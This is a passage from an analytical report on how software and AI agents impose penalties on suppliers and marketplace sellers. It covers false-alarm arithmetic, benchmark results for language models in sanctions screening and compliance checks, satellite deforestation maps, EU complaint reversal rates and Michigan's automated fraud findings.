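| Retailers' deductions for late or incomplete deliveries | Acts alone where the accounts system subtracts the fine | Handle disputes |
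| Supplier compliance tools at Gap and ASOS | Recommends, by checking documents and flagging risks | Decide what to do about the supplier |

**Marketplaces.** Listing removals are the clearest case of software acting alone on a large scale. Amazon reports that in 2024 it removed over 2.6 million products under its rules on offensive and controversial items, and that automated tools identified, reviewed and removed the vast majority. The same document also gives a total of over 3.1 million by July 2024, so the number is uncertain. Staff checked an average of 15,000 listing changes a day by hand. Amazon says it tests the precision of a new control before using it.

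Black Enterprise also repeats Amazon's claim that its controls block more than 99 percent of suspected counterfeits without the brand having to act. The percentage counts suspected cases, so it could include genuine products that Amazon blocked by mistake.

Amazon gives software less freedom when the consequences are more serious. Each seller has an account health score from 0 to 1,000, which counts accumulated violations towards suspension. Specialists call or email sellers whose accounts are at risk, but this does not establish whether a person must approve a suspension. By contrast, when software flags customers who may be buying chemicals to make explosives, risk managers review every result because a mistaken report to the authorities could harm the customer.

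In 2026, Amazon tightened some of its delivery rules and narrowed some of its penalties. *Amazon blocks the failing FBM offer, not the account, from August 31* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon now uses four metrics to judge each product that sellers ship themselves. Amazon emails a warning before blocking a product that fails, and the rest of the seller's account stays open. Sellers dispute how much notice they get and what Amazon means by a "temporary" block.

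The marketing agency Netpeak describes a related change in *What Happens When Amazon Suppresses Your Listing?* (2026). Amazon used to take many listings down as soon as it detected a problem and keep them down during an appeal. Under the new process, sellers first get time to fix the problem, and the listing stays up while Amazon reviews an appeal. If Amazon applies this as described, a wrongly accused seller no longer loses sales while waiting for a person to look at the evidence.

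Two automatic rules can also affect each other. According to ChannelEngine's *Marketplace Talk* (2026), a newsletter from a company that sells marketplace software, Amazon sellers in Germany and the UK who ship their own goods risk losing listings if they deliver fewer than 90 percent of orders on time. Amazon also switches sellers from a default handling time of two days to one, and overrides any handling time set more than a day longer than the seller actually takes. Shorter handling times leave less room for delays, so these changes could push some sellers below the 90 percent threshold.

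Etsy, a marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, comes closest to using language models for enforcement. *Etsy to Work on Letting Sellers Appeal Listing Policy Violations* (Steiner, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it expanded its use of language-model detection in 2025 and that this is already improving speed and accuracy. Etsy has described different arrangements for what happens after its software detects a violation. EcommerceBytes' *Etsy Polices Its Site with AI* cites an earlier statement that listings flagged under the handmade policy would stay active but disappear from search until a specialist reviewed them, typically within 24 hours. This limits what the software can do alone, though a listing hidden from search will probably sell very little. EcommerceBytes could not tell whether Etsy still required this review before removing a listing.

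Better detection can greatly increase the number of penalties. Etsy's *2024 Transparency Report* says the company removed twice as many listings in 2023 as in 2022, largely because it had improved its automated detection. Removals fell by 25 percent in 2024 but were still about 50 percent above the 2022 level.

Etsy's appeals have expanded more slowly. Sellers could already appeal action against a whole account, but in 2025 only a group of sellers could appeal decisions on single listings, and only for violations of Etsy's Creativity Standards. Etsy's *New ways to navigate listing removals* (2026) promises all sellers appeals across most policy areas by the end of 2026. Until then, some sellers can lose a listing to an automated mistake and have no formal way to contest it.

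The fashion marketplace SHEIN gives users six months to challenge action against their account, according to its *Digital Services Act* page, which also links to the company's regular reports on content moderation. The page does not state whether software or a person takes the action, so it gives no basis for placing SHEIN in the table.

In the first half of 2025, 99 percent of platforms' moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms and conditions, according to European Commission figures reported by Agence Europe (2026). The figures cover social media as well as marketplaces. Over two years, the platforms reversed 30 percent of the decisions that users contested.

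**Payments and deductions.** A sanctions screening system compares the names on a payment with official lists. If it finds a possible match, it typically stops the payment until an analyst decides whether the payee is the listed person, and often it isn't. The software leaves that decision to the analyst, but the supplier still goes unpaid during the review.

Deductions for late or incomplete deliveries need less judgement. A retailer's accounts system can compare the delivery window with the time the warehouse scanned the goods, calculate the fine and subtract it from the next payment. If nobody reviews the fine first, the software has acted alone, and the supplier has to open a dispute to get its money back. None of this requires machine learning. An AI agent might help work out who was at fault, for example by reading emails that show the retailer's own warehouse turned the truck away.

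Language-model agents are more prominent in supplier compliance tools, but they mostly handle documents. Textalks' *ASOS and Gap deploy AI as fashion traceability rules tighten* (2026) reports that Gap chose the software company Inspectorio in April 2026, and that ASOS is using TrusTrace to map its suppliers from clothing factories back to the sources of raw materials. Such platforms extract information from audits and certificates, identify missing documents and check suppliers against risk databases.

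Inspectorio's *AI-Powered Supply Chain Orchestration* describes "copilots" that make recommendations to staff and "agents" that validate documents, check regulations and write reports. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Gap Inc. taps Inspectorio AI platform for greater traceability* mentions "automated task execution" at Gap, which could mean anything from requesting a certificate to blocking an order. These descriptions suggest that the tools recommend actions rather than enforce rules. A brand could change that, for instance by setting its purchasing system to hold any order whose documents fail validation.

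Inspectorio told Business Insider that preparing a compliance report by hand can take at least 30 hours per purchase order, and that AI agents could cut this to about one hour, including human review. Textalks describes this as a vendor's claim that no independent auditor has checked. Even if the estimate is accurate, it does not separate review time from software time, so readers can't tell whether a person spends five minutes checking the evidence or 50. Textalks also notes that automation cannot correct unreliable data from suppliers, so a faster report may contain the same errors.

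### Adoption figures

Surveys and forecasts suggest that AI agents are spreading quickly through supply chains, but they contain little information about penalties. A 2026 article by the consultancy Deloitte cites an IBM publication from April 2025 in which more than half of the supply chain executives surveyed reported deploying AI agents to automate workflows. The article does not give the number of executives or the wording of the question, and IBM sells AI agents. An executive whose only agent matches invoices to orders could truthfully answer yes.

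Deloitte also quotes two 2025 forecasts from the research firm Gartner. Gartner predicted that 40 percent of business applications would include task-specific AI agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5 percent. It also predicted that by 2030, half of the supply chain software that spans several departments would use agents to carry out decisions autonomously. Both forecasts describe what software will be able to do, but companies that buy it may leave the autonomous features switched off.

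Deloitte proposes agents that would monitor supplier risk and book carriers without approval, but it leaves the most serious steps to people, who would make the final decision to remove a supplier and resolve disputes with carriers. *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*, a guide for manufacturers from the law firm Foley & Lardner, likewise concentrates on agents that place orders and route shipments. Its examples of failure, such as an agent that orders too much stock, mainly cost the firm that runs the agent, whereas the firm has less reason to notice a wrongful suspension because the supplier bears most of the cost.

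None of these figures measures how many firms let an agent penalise a partner without approval. Measuring that would require asking firms which penalties their agents can impose and whether anyone approves them first.

Black Enterprise cites two surveys of Amazon sellers about account suspensions. In one by Entresource, 22 percent of more than 300 sellers said Amazon had suspended their account at least once, while in one by SmartScout, 35 percent of 325 sellers had experienced a suspension. Random samples of this size would rarely differ so much by chance, so the surveys probably reached different kinds of sellers or asked different questions. Neither result separates suspensions by software from those by staff, or justified suspensions from mistakes.

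## How often does monitoring find a violation that is not there?

Suppose 40 of the clothing retailer's 2,000 suppliers use undeclared factories, and the retailer's monitoring flags 90 percent of those 40 and 5 percent of the other 1,960. It would correctly flag 36 suppliers and wrongly flag 98, so about 73 percent of its 134 flags would be false.

The same monitoring classifies 1,898 of the 2,000 suppliers correctly, which makes it 95 percent accurate. That figure is not reassuring, because software that never flagged any supplier would be 98 percent accurate.

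Researchers have measured the accuracy of several tools that an enforcement agent could use, including satellite maps of forests and language models that compare names. The tests used labelled documents, map samples and invented customers, and none involved an agent that penalised real suppliers.

### When violations are rare

Let b be the share of suppliers in breach, c the share of breaches that the monitoring catches, and f the share of innocent suppliers that it flags. The probability that a flagged supplier is guilty is

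b × c / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

The table keeps the retailer's monitoring the same (c = 90 percent, f = 5 percent) and changes only how common the breach is.

| Suppliers in breach, out of 2,000 | True flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.5%) | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 40 (2%) | 36 | 98 | 27% |
| 200 (10%) | 180 | 90 | 67% |
| 728 (36.4%) | 655 | 64 | 91% |

The last row uses the rate of unauthorised subcontracting that Caro and colleagues found among clothing orders. If the retailer's suppliers subcontracted without authorisation at that rate, a flag would be strong evidence. For a rarer breach, such as forced labour in a factory that the retailer has already inspected, the same software would mostly flag innocent suppliers. The retailer therefore can't judge how far to trust a flag from a vendor's catch rate and false alarm rate without also knowing how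 common the breach is.

Under the thresholds derived earlier, a 27 percent probability of guilt is enough to hold a shipment, which requires about 5 percent, but not to suspend a supplier, which requires 75 percent. Suspending all 134 suppliers would prevent $3.6 million in harm but cause $29.4 million in losses from wrongful suspensions. Holding one shipment from each would prevent the same harm at a cost of $490,000. For winter coats in November, even the holds would cost more than the harm they prevented.

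Even if the monitoring caught all 40 guilty suppliers, the share of flags that were correct would rise only from 27 to 29 percent. To raise that share to 75 percent at the current catch rate, the retailer would have to cut its false alarm rate from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent.

A second check can reduce false accusations more cheaply than a better first check. If it had the same error rates as the first, and its mistakes were independent, it would again flag about 32 of the guilty suppliers and 5 of the innocent ones. About 87 percent of the suppliers flagged twice would then be guilty. The second check has to use different evidence, though. Another model that reads the same mistaken shipping document will probably repeat the error, while a visit to the factory might expose it.

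Frequent monitoring makes it more likely that an innocent supplier will be flagged. If the 5 percent false alarm rate applied separately to each order, an innocent supplier with 12 orders a year would have a 46 percent chance of at least one false flag. In practice, the errors would probably cluster on certain suppliers, such as those with common names or outdated capacity figures. Software that counts past flags as evidence would then treat these suppliers as repeat offenders.

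### Names on a sanctions list

Sanctions screening has the most careful measurements, partly because each possible match is either the listed person or company or somebody else.

Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) released 755,540 pairs of records from sanctions lists, company registers and similar sources in *OpenSanctions Pairs*. Analysts at OpenSanctions, an organisation that combines such lists, decided whether two records described the same entity, and their decisions are treated as correct here. About a third of the pairs followed automatically from those decisions. The organisation's rule-based matcher found 99.4 percent of the true matches, and 84.5 percent of the matches it proposed were right. GPT-4o found 99.1 percent of the true matches, and 98.8 percent of its proposed matches were right.

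Those results do not carry over to a list of ordinary suppliers, because 76.9 percent of the pairs in the dataset were true matches. The rule-based matcher wrongly matched about 62 percent of the pairs that were different entities, and GPT-4o about 4 percent, as calculated from the published counts. These pairs were difficult because an earlier filter had removed records with nothing in common. For example, the rule-based matcher gave a score of 0.98 out of 1 to two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who had the same name but different fathers and national identity numbers.

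*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tested newer models on a task closer to enforcement, applying a written policy to each case. Three current open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own computers, did the work of a junior analyst who either clears an alert or escalates it to an investigator. The policy allowed them to clear an alert only on clear evidence that the customer was someone else. Either the customer's date of birth had to conflict with every date on the list, or the name had to be different and not just another spelling. A small discrepancy, such as a swapped day and month, did not count as a conflict.

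Huyut tested sanctions screening on 12,200 invented customers, so the correct answer for each was known. Of these, 1,200 were people on the UK or EU sanctions lists, under various spellings. The rest included people with a listed person's name but a different date of birth, and people with the same date of birth but a different surname. Conventional name-matching software raised alerts on 1,653 customers who were not on the lists. A fixed rule that checked only dates of birth escalated 298 of those alerts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash escalated 206, Qwen 3.8 Flash Next escalated 86, and Gemma 4 31B escalated 7.

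Nearly a tenth of Huyut's customers were on a sanctions list, far more than any bank or retailer would expect. The table applies the error rates from both studies to 2,000 possible matches, 40 of them real. The two studies used different cases, so the rows are comparable only within the same study.

| Test and method | Wrongly matched or escalated | True matches caught | Share of flags right if 40 of 2,000 are real |
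|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues: rule-based matcher | 62% | 99% | 3% |
| Smith and colleagues: GPT-4o | 4% | 99% | 34% |
| Huyut: fixed date rule | 18% | 100% | 10% |
| Huyut: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 12% | 98% | 14% |
| Huyut: Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 5% | 98% | 28% |
| Huyut: Gemma 4 31B | 0.4% | 98% | 83% |

Gemma's result would meet the retailer's 75 percent threshold for a severe action. But it is based on seven errors among invented customers, and every listed person in the test had a recorded date of birth. Real supplier records often lack the one detail that would confirm or rule out a match.

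The models also cleared people they should have stopped. In a safety test planned in advance, Huyut checked whether each model's miss rate was at most two percentage points higher than the fixed rule's. All three models passed, but only because of a programming error. For 21 listed customers, the program had changed the date of birth so much that the policy called for clearing them. The fixed rule cleared them, and this was wrongly counted as missing listed persons. Once Huyut excluded these customers, the rule missed nobody, the models missed about 2 percent, and no model passed.

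The models made different kinds of errors. DeepSeek mostly treated small date discrepancies as conflicts, although the policy listed them as exceptions. Gemma tended to mistake a changed word order or a typing error for a different name. In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen correctly assessed the name and the date but still cleared the customer. An auditor who read only the explanation would have found nothing wrong. Software could catch this error by comparing the model's assessments with its decision.

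Two economists at the Federal Reserve Board ran an earlier test on companies, which matter more to a retailer than individuals do. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from US sanctions lists and had GPT-4o write close variants of each. Some variants were meant to be the same company, such as "N.P.C. Int'l" for "NPC International", and others a different one, such as "NVC International". On average, the language models produced 92 percent fewer false alarms than the best conventional method and found 11 percent more of the true matches.

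With 92 percent fewer false alarms, the retailer would have about 8 instead of 98, and 82 percent of its flags would be right. But the sample covered ten countries whose main languages use the Latin alphabet, and it left out Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Persian names, which are common on US lists. The sample was also designed so that half of its pairs were true matches. The language models were more than 10,000 times slower than conventional matching, so Allen and Hatfield propose using them only for uncertain cases. This nearly halved the running time without reducing accuracy.

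Even perfect name matching would miss companies that are not on a sanctions list themselves but fall under US sanctions because of who owns them.

### What companies and newspapers write about forced labour

Language models do much worse when they have to judge whether a text meets a legal standard. *Judging by the Rules* (Xu, Arodi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on statements from a dataset of 5,731 that companies had submitted under Australia's Modern Slavery Act, which requires large companies to report what they do about modern slavery. The models had to decide whether each sentence met a given criterion, such as describing the risks in the company's supply chain.

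The researchers scored the models by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model finds most of the qualifying sentences and wrongly accepts few others. Averaged over nine criteria, GPT-4o scored 0.617 when given three worked examples, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.548. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task scored 0.639. On descriptions of risk, it scored 0.712, compared with 0.450 for GPT-4o. No model scored above 0.518 on whether companies assess the effectiveness of their measures. Newer models might do better on all criteria.

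A positive result in this test means that a sentence complies with the law, so a false negative, in which the model misses a compliant sentence, may lead to a false accusation against a company. The risk is greatest for requirements that a company satisfies only once. Fewer than 1 percent of the sentences in the data show that a company's board approved the statement, so a model that misses the one relevant sentence could report that the board never approved it. The researchers' model sometimes rejected approvals because PDF conversion had broken up the text and words such as "approved by" were missing, which could lead to a supplier being wrongly accused.

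The labels in this dataset reflect an annotator's reading of the Act, which can be technical. According to one statement, the boards of the three companies it covered had approved it. The model classified this as approval, but the label was "no", apparently because joint statements have to meet additional conditions. An agent that penalised the companies would be penalising them over a formality.

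Even a perfect score would not show what happens in a factory. One criterion asks how a company remedies cases of modern slavery, and a company that has found none can meet it by describing what it would do about a hypothetical case. A company that never looks for forced labour could therefore write an excellent answer. Leaving out a paragraph could also cause a company to fail even if it takes good care of its workers. Monitoring of this kind can support a request for a corrected statement, but it gives little reason to hold goods.

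News reports come closer to actual events, but they pose a different problem. Wang, Montabon and Rozier (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Feature Extraction for Identifying Forced Labor in Supply Chains*, collected more than 340 articles and classified 125 incidents by hand as forced labour in a supply chain. They recorded 25 features of each incident, such as the product, the country and whether the employer provided housing. They also designed an automated version in which GPT-4 answers a series of questions about an article, starting with whether it mentions forced labour, and the answers produce a relevance score.

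The paper reports no accuracy figures for the automated version. No one could calculate a false alarm rate for the indicators from its data either, because all 125 cases are incidents of forced labour and there are no comparable companies without it. Employer-provided housing may be common among the incidents, but it is a useful indicator only if it is less common among companies without forced labour. The cut-off for relevance depends partly on how many articles the researchers want to keep, which is reasonable for building a dataset but would be a poor basis for a penalty.

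The researchers' earlier work with synthetic data suggested that forced labour is more likely when a product crosses a border and either the country or the product is high-risk. A country counts as high-risk if it scores 50 or less out of 100 on a corruption index. The retailer imports most of its clothes, so a trigger based on this pattern would flag every supplier in such a country, whatever its own conduct. It would also miss one of the real incidents in the news data, because the researchers had marked neither the country nor the product as high-risk. In that incident, 24 people were indicted over trafficked workers who were forced to pick onions.

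### Farms seen from space

An importer can check a farm against the EU's deforestation rule by comparing the farm's coordinates with a map of forests in 2020 and then looking for later clearing in satellite images. This is harder for coffee and cocoa because many small farmers grow them under taller trees, and from above such a farm can look like forest.

*Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation* (Jiang, Raichuk and colleagues, 2026) examines how often monitoring finds false violations by comparing its own map of tree crops, made from satellite images, with forest maps from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service. The first version of the JRC's forest cover map classified 5.5 million hectares of the mapped tree crops as forest. The second version classified 3.27 million hectares of them as forest.

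A disagreement between two maps does not show which one is wrong, so the researchers also checked the maps against reference points that people had labelled by hand as tree crops or something else, using very detailed images from 2020. The labels relied only on what people could see in the images, not on farm visits. The first JRC version misclassified 43 percent of the reference samples and the second 10 percent, compared with 4 percent for the researchers' own map. However, after adjusting for how rare tree crops are, the researchers estimated that their map finds only 66 percent of the area under tree crops.

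Between the two versions of the JRC map, the area of disagreement fell by 53 percent in Brazil but by only 12 percent in Colombia, where many small farms grow coffee among shade trees. The newer map generally classified Colombia's large oil palm plantations correctly, so if an importer's agent relied on it, the remaining false alarms would fall mostly on small farmers, who have the least money to contest them.

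A false alarm can arise in three steps:

1. The map shows a shaded coffee farm as forest in 2020.
2. A few years later, the farmer cuts down old trees to replant, and a satellite records the loss of tree cover.
3. The software concludes that the farmer cleared a forest after the cut-off date, although the land was a farm all along.

Replanting of this kind is common. Jiang and colleagues inspected historical images of a sample of places where tree crops they had mapped overlapped with recorded losses of forest cover between 2000 and 2020. In 36 percent of the sample, the loss came from converting forest to tree crops, and in 35 percent it came from replanting or other work on an existing plantation. In these places, a recorded loss was about as likely to come from ordinary farming as from deforestation.

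Monitoring can also miss real forest clearing. *Is sub-metre resolution necessary for cocoa mapping?* (2026), a study of Côte d'Ivoire, notes that earlier research repeatedly confused shaded cocoa with forest, and that this can add to both false detections and missed ones. If a map shows a real forest as an established cocoa farm, later clearing will look like replanting.

Jiang and colleagues point out that the EU rule requires due diligence based on location data and that maps alone cannot settle compliance. A map is well suited to choosing which farms to ask about. The importer could then request a dated photograph or a record of an earlier harvest, which might show that the coffee was there before 2021. A map that shows no deforestation doesn't establish compliance either, since a satellite cannot show who has the legal right to farm the land.

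### Suppliers with few records

Some suppliers cannot provide the data that would clear them. *EU anti-deforestation law delayed for second year*, in Kenya's *The Standard*, reports that many of the country's coffee farmers are struggling to meet the law's requirements, which include the coordinates of every plot. A farmer who lacks those coordinates may never have cut down a tree. Many countries also track farmers' data in incompatible systems.

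Missing coordinates can still prevent a sale, because the importer needs them to show that the coffee complies. But the farmer may not have caused any deforestation, so the agent should record missing paperwork and deforestation as separate findings. A farmer with missing paperwork needs help completing it, while a finding of deforestation could lead to a termination or a report to an authority. If the software stores both under one code for non-compliance, a missing document may later be mistaken for evidence of deforestation.

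Sometimes the law does not require the missing document. Under the revised rule, micro and small operators need only a one-off, simplified declaration, according to The National Law Review's *What to Expect on the EU Deforestation-Free Regulation in 2026* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU expands deforestation regulation scope, but major exemptions remain* (2026) reports that the Commission also adopted a measure to remove leather from the rule, subject to scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Council. If that takes effect and the retailer forgets to update its software, its agent could hold leather belts because they lack documents the rule does not require.

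How software treats missing data can matter more than the missing data itself. In one of their instructions, Smith and colleagues told their models to treat two records as the same entity unless there was proof of a difference. That is a cautious choice for sanctions, but the typical record in their data had only five completed fields. A small supplier with little more than a name on file has few details to distinguish it from a sanctioned company, so it is more likely to be mistaken for one.

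In the news-based system that Wang and colleagues describe, a gap has the opposite effect, because the answer scores zero if an article does not mention something. A company that no journalist has written about never enters the data. The researchers also wanted to record how often a company changed its location, since frequent moves might suggest it had something to hide, but they dropped the feature because the news articles never contained that information.

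One tool could therefore flag a small workshop that another overlooks. To find out which its own software would do, a retailer can test it on suppliers it has already inspected, after deleting some of their records. If the risk scores rise, the software is partly measuring how well a supplier keeps records.

### Violations that stay hidden

In the retailer's example, the monitoring misses 4 of the 40 guilty suppliers. The example can give that number only because it assumes that someone knows which suppliers are guilty. Real suppliers hide breaches. A factory that knows when an inspector is coming can bring work back from its subcontractor for the day, send home workers it should not employ, or prepare a second set of wage records. Wang and colleagues warn that data on illicit supply chains are sparse and often deliberately corrupted. A model trained on past audit reports will learn to recognise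 suppliers that prepared badly for audits.

Ordinary spelling differences can hide a violation without any deceit. In the test by Huyut, conventional matching found every listed person whose name appeared exactly as on the list, but only 69 percent of those whose Arabic names had Turkish spellings, such as "Abdurrahman" for "Abd al-Rahman". A method that compares the meaning and form of names across languages raised this to 74 percent. The remaining people never triggered an alert, so no model or analyst could catch them. This loss was many times larger than the roughly 2 percent that the language models missed afterwards, but a firm that checked only the models' decisions would not see it.

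Successful appeals cannot reveal missed breaches either, because only penalized suppliers appeal. To find missed breaches, the retailer would have to investigate suppliers that its software has not flagged. In the example, 4 of the 1,866 unflagged suppliers are in breach, so the retailer would need to inspect about 470 at random to expect to find one. Inspecting mainly suppliers with few records or names from other alphabets might find more breaches with fewer visits, but it would no longer give an unbiased estimate of how many the monitoring misses.

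## What happened where penalties were issued automatically?

Online marketplaces are the largest current case of automatic penalties, and they publish how often they reverse decisions after complaints. Two older cases give firmer evidence of error. Michigan rechecked tens of thousands of fraud findings made by its software, and British judges examined how the Post Office pursued branch operators over shortfalls reported by its accounting software. Neither older case involved AI agents, and the marketplaces' complaint figures do not separate decisions by AI agents from those by older software or staff.

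### Complaints at online marketplaces

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can complain when a large platform removes their content or suspends their account, and the platform then reviews its own decision. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an unofficial compilation of the platforms' reports for July to December 2025, gives these outcomes:

| Service | Complaints | Share reversed in full or in part |
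|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 427,067 | 67.1% |
| SHEIN | 514,510 | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2,259,329 | 90.3% |
| All large platforms that disclosed outcomes | 45,325,694 | 39.1% |

The shopping services reversed a much larger share of contested decisions than most social media platforms. TikTok reversed 46.2 percent and YouTube only 9.6 percent. One possible reason is that a product removal often depends on a document, such as a safety certificate, that the seller can supply later, while a document rarely settles a dispute over whether a video is hateful.

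These percentages are second-hand and based on the platforms' own counts and definitions. SHEIN's transparency report for the same six months is a better source for an exact figure, though original reports can be unreliable too. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports that eight social media platforms filed under a common EU template, and found problems with consistency and completeness at all eight. For example, YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. The study did not cover marketplaces.

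In the second half of 2023, Amazon received 131,821 complaints and reversed its decision in 36,408 cases, or about 28 percent, according to its *EU Store Transparency Report* (2024). Two years later, it had more than three times as many complaints and more than twice the reversal rate. Its enforcement may have gotten worse, or it may have become more willing to restore products. The way of counting also changed. In its *Audit Implementation Report* (2025), Amazon promised to adopt the common EU template for the report due in February 2026, so the two percentages may not measure quite the same thing.

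### From a reversal rate to an error rate

*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calls the reversal rate the closest thing the Act provides to a self-graded error rate. The two can be far apart, because a reversal rate covers only the penalties that somebody contested. Let k be the number of complaints per penalty and R the share of complaints that end in a reversal. Let g be the share of reversals that corrected a real mistake, and s the share of all wrongful penalties that a complaint undid. The share of all penalties that were wrong is then

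k × R × g / s

Suppose a marketplace imposes 10,000 penalties, receives 1,000 complaints and reverses the penalty in 67 percent of those cases, close to Amazon's reversal rate. The table shows how much the error rate depends on the two numbers the marketplace does not publish.

| What happened | g | s | Share of all penalties that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reversal corrected a mistake, and every wronged seller complained and won | 100% | 100% | 6.7% |
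| Every reversal corrected a mistake, but only a quarter of wronged sellers complained and won | 100% | 25% | 26.8% |
| Half the reversals followed new documents, and every wronged seller complained and won | 50% | 100% | 3.4% |
| Half the reversals followed new documents, and only a quarter of wronged sellers complained and won | 50% | 25% | 13.4% |

A reversal after new documents does not necessarily mean the original decision was wrong. If a toy's safety certificate was missing when the software removed the listing, the removal was correct on the evidence available. The marketplace could still have avoided the removal by asking for the certificate first. A very high reversal rate is therefore a reason to change the procedure, even if the software made few mistakes.

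Some wronged sellers never complain, because the product earns too little to be worth the effort or because they fear further trouble. In the second half of 2023, for example, Amazon took action against 3,415 users for repeatedly submitting unfounded notices or complaints. Such penalties deter abuse, but a seller who is unsure of the rules may not know when repeated complaints count as abuse.

Some complaints did not involve a penalised seller. In the same half-year, 3,470 of the complaints to Amazon came from people who had reported content as illegal and disagreed with Amazon's decision to leave it up. Reversing one of those decisions could mean taking action against a seller. The other 128,351 contested action against content that a user had uploaded, which could be a product listing or a customer's review.

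Not every complaint concerned a decision made by software alone, either. Amazon took 280 million actions on its own initiative in those six months and described 33 million of them, about 12 percent, as fully automated. That share is surprisingly small given how many of its 2024 removals of offensive products Amazon credited to automated tools. The share probably varies by product type, and it also depends on how much human involvement Amazon allows in a decision it calls fully automated.

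Social media companies have been inconsistent in reporting how much of their moderation is automated. The EU has one system for summary reports and another for records of individual decisions. Trujillo and colleagues cite earlier research which found that X, Facebook and Instagram disclosed heavy use of fully automated moderation in their summaries but did not describe the decisions as fully automated in their individual records. A firm that wanted to compare its software's mistakes with its employees' would have to record who or what made each decision and define "automated" the same way throughout.

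Amazon also stated that 93 percent of its fully automated decisions were accurate. If the other 7 percent were wrong, its systems made about 2.3 million wrong decisions in half a year. Amazon reversed 36,408 decisions after complaints, so even if every reversal corrected an automated mistake, complaints would have undone less than 2 percent of those mistakes.

That comparison is imperfect because the report does not define "accurate", one complaint might cover many listings, and Amazon may have corrected other mistakes itself. Amazon says it keeps auditing its automated tools after launch and withdraws those that are no longer accurate enough. Still, the gap is so large that complaints probably covered only a small part of the problem.

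### How Amazon handled complaints

Amazon's median time to resolve a complaint was one day in the second half of 2023. That is quick, but a median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took.

The accounting firm KPMG audited Amazon's compliance with the Act from July 2024 to June 2025 and gave it a "Negative" opinion overall. Under the EU's audit rules, one failed requirement is enough for that result. KPMG reached a negative conclusion on 7 of 88 requirements, none of which concerned the complaint-handling procedure. The audit is some evidence that Amazon ran that procedure as the Act requires, but it does not show that Amazon decided the complaints correctly. KPMG also measured compliance partly against benchmarks Amazon supplied.

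The audit found more serious problems with what Amazon told people before they complained. A platform must give an affected user a statement of reasons, including whether it used automated means. During the first half of the audit period, Amazon did not fix problems that the previous year's audit had found in these statements, so KPMG sampled only statements from the second half. More than 5 percent of the sample still did not disclose the use of automated means. A seller who does not know that software made the decision has less reason to suspect a mechanical mistake, such as a keyword taken out of context.

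Amazon replied that none of the findings affected "the selling experience", but it promised to review its templates for statements of reasons by the end of 2025. Its claim is hard to accept in the case of a wrongly accused seller, who learns from the statement what to dispute.

KPMG also rechecked a random selection of figures in the two transparency reports that Amazon published during the audit period and found them complete and accurate, which makes simple counting errors in those reports less likely. The check did not cover the figures for the second half of 2025, and an accurate count of reversals still leaves the error rate unknown.

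Other marketplaces have been criticized or have disclosed less. In March 2026, an alliance of German consumer groups reported technical barriers, manipulative design and limited transparency in complaint systems at ten platforms, including Amazon, SHEIN, Temu and AliExpress, according to MLex's *Major platforms’ DSA reporting failures flagged by German consumer groups* (2026). The investigation appears to have focused on people reporting illegal content, so sellers contesting a removal may have had a different experience. According to KPMG's comparison of platforms' audits, Temu had not published an audit under the Act by December 2025.

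A seller who loses an internal complaint can go to an outside body, but few users do. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports 14,989 such disputes across all large platforms in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints the platforms decided. The outside bodies had decided 7,770, and 85.5 percent of those went against the platform. Six months earlier, the share was 52 percent for closed disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users who go this far may have unusually strong cases, so neither figure can be applied to platform decisions in general.

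Outside review can also be slow and may not bind the platform. EU sellers took only two disputes with Amazon to mediation in the second half of 2023, and the median duration was 56 days. The mediator sided with Amazon in one and partly with the seller in the other. Amazon did not carry out the recommendation in the second dispute because legal proceedings were under way.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

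Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Among other tasks, MiDAS compared claims for unemployment benefits with employers' records and treated certain discrepancies as signs of fraud. Until August 2015, it could also issue a fraud finding without an employee reviewing the case.

Claimants later described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal lawsuit against companies and officials involved with the system. The software raised false alarms partly because employers reported earnings by quarter, and it spread the total evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earned a total of $6,500 in January and February, lost her job, and truthfully claimed benefits in March. The software would spread her wages over all 13 weeks of the quarter, at $500 a week, and flag her for hiding income in March.

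The software then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to the person's online benefits account. Many people had stopped claiming benefits by then and had no reason to check the account. If they did not answer within ten days, the software could treat their silence as grounds for a fraud finding. The state demanded the benefits back, along with a penalty of up to four times the amount. A disputed $3,000 could become a debt of $15,000, before interest. The agency collected the debts from people's wages and tax refunds, and some people learned of the accusation only when the agency took their money.

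The agency eventually reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from this period. The official results, published in 2017, separate findings made by software alone from those involving an employee. The last column is calculated from the percentages.

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
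| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Accounts of MiDAS often give a figure of 93 percent, which comes from an earlier review of 22,427 automatic findings. The 85 percent figure covers the larger group.

These figures are more informative than a marketplace's reversal rate because the agency rechecked findings whether or not the person had appealed. Some people wrongly found to have committed fraud may still have been overpaid because of an honest mistake, but that does not justify a fourfold penalty for fraud.

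The findings with human involvement were wrong about half as often, which suggests that employees prevented some mistakes. But the agency did not assign cases to employees at random. Employees may have received cases with better evidence, or cases in which the claimant had answered the questionnaire, so the comparison cannot show how much difference the employees made.

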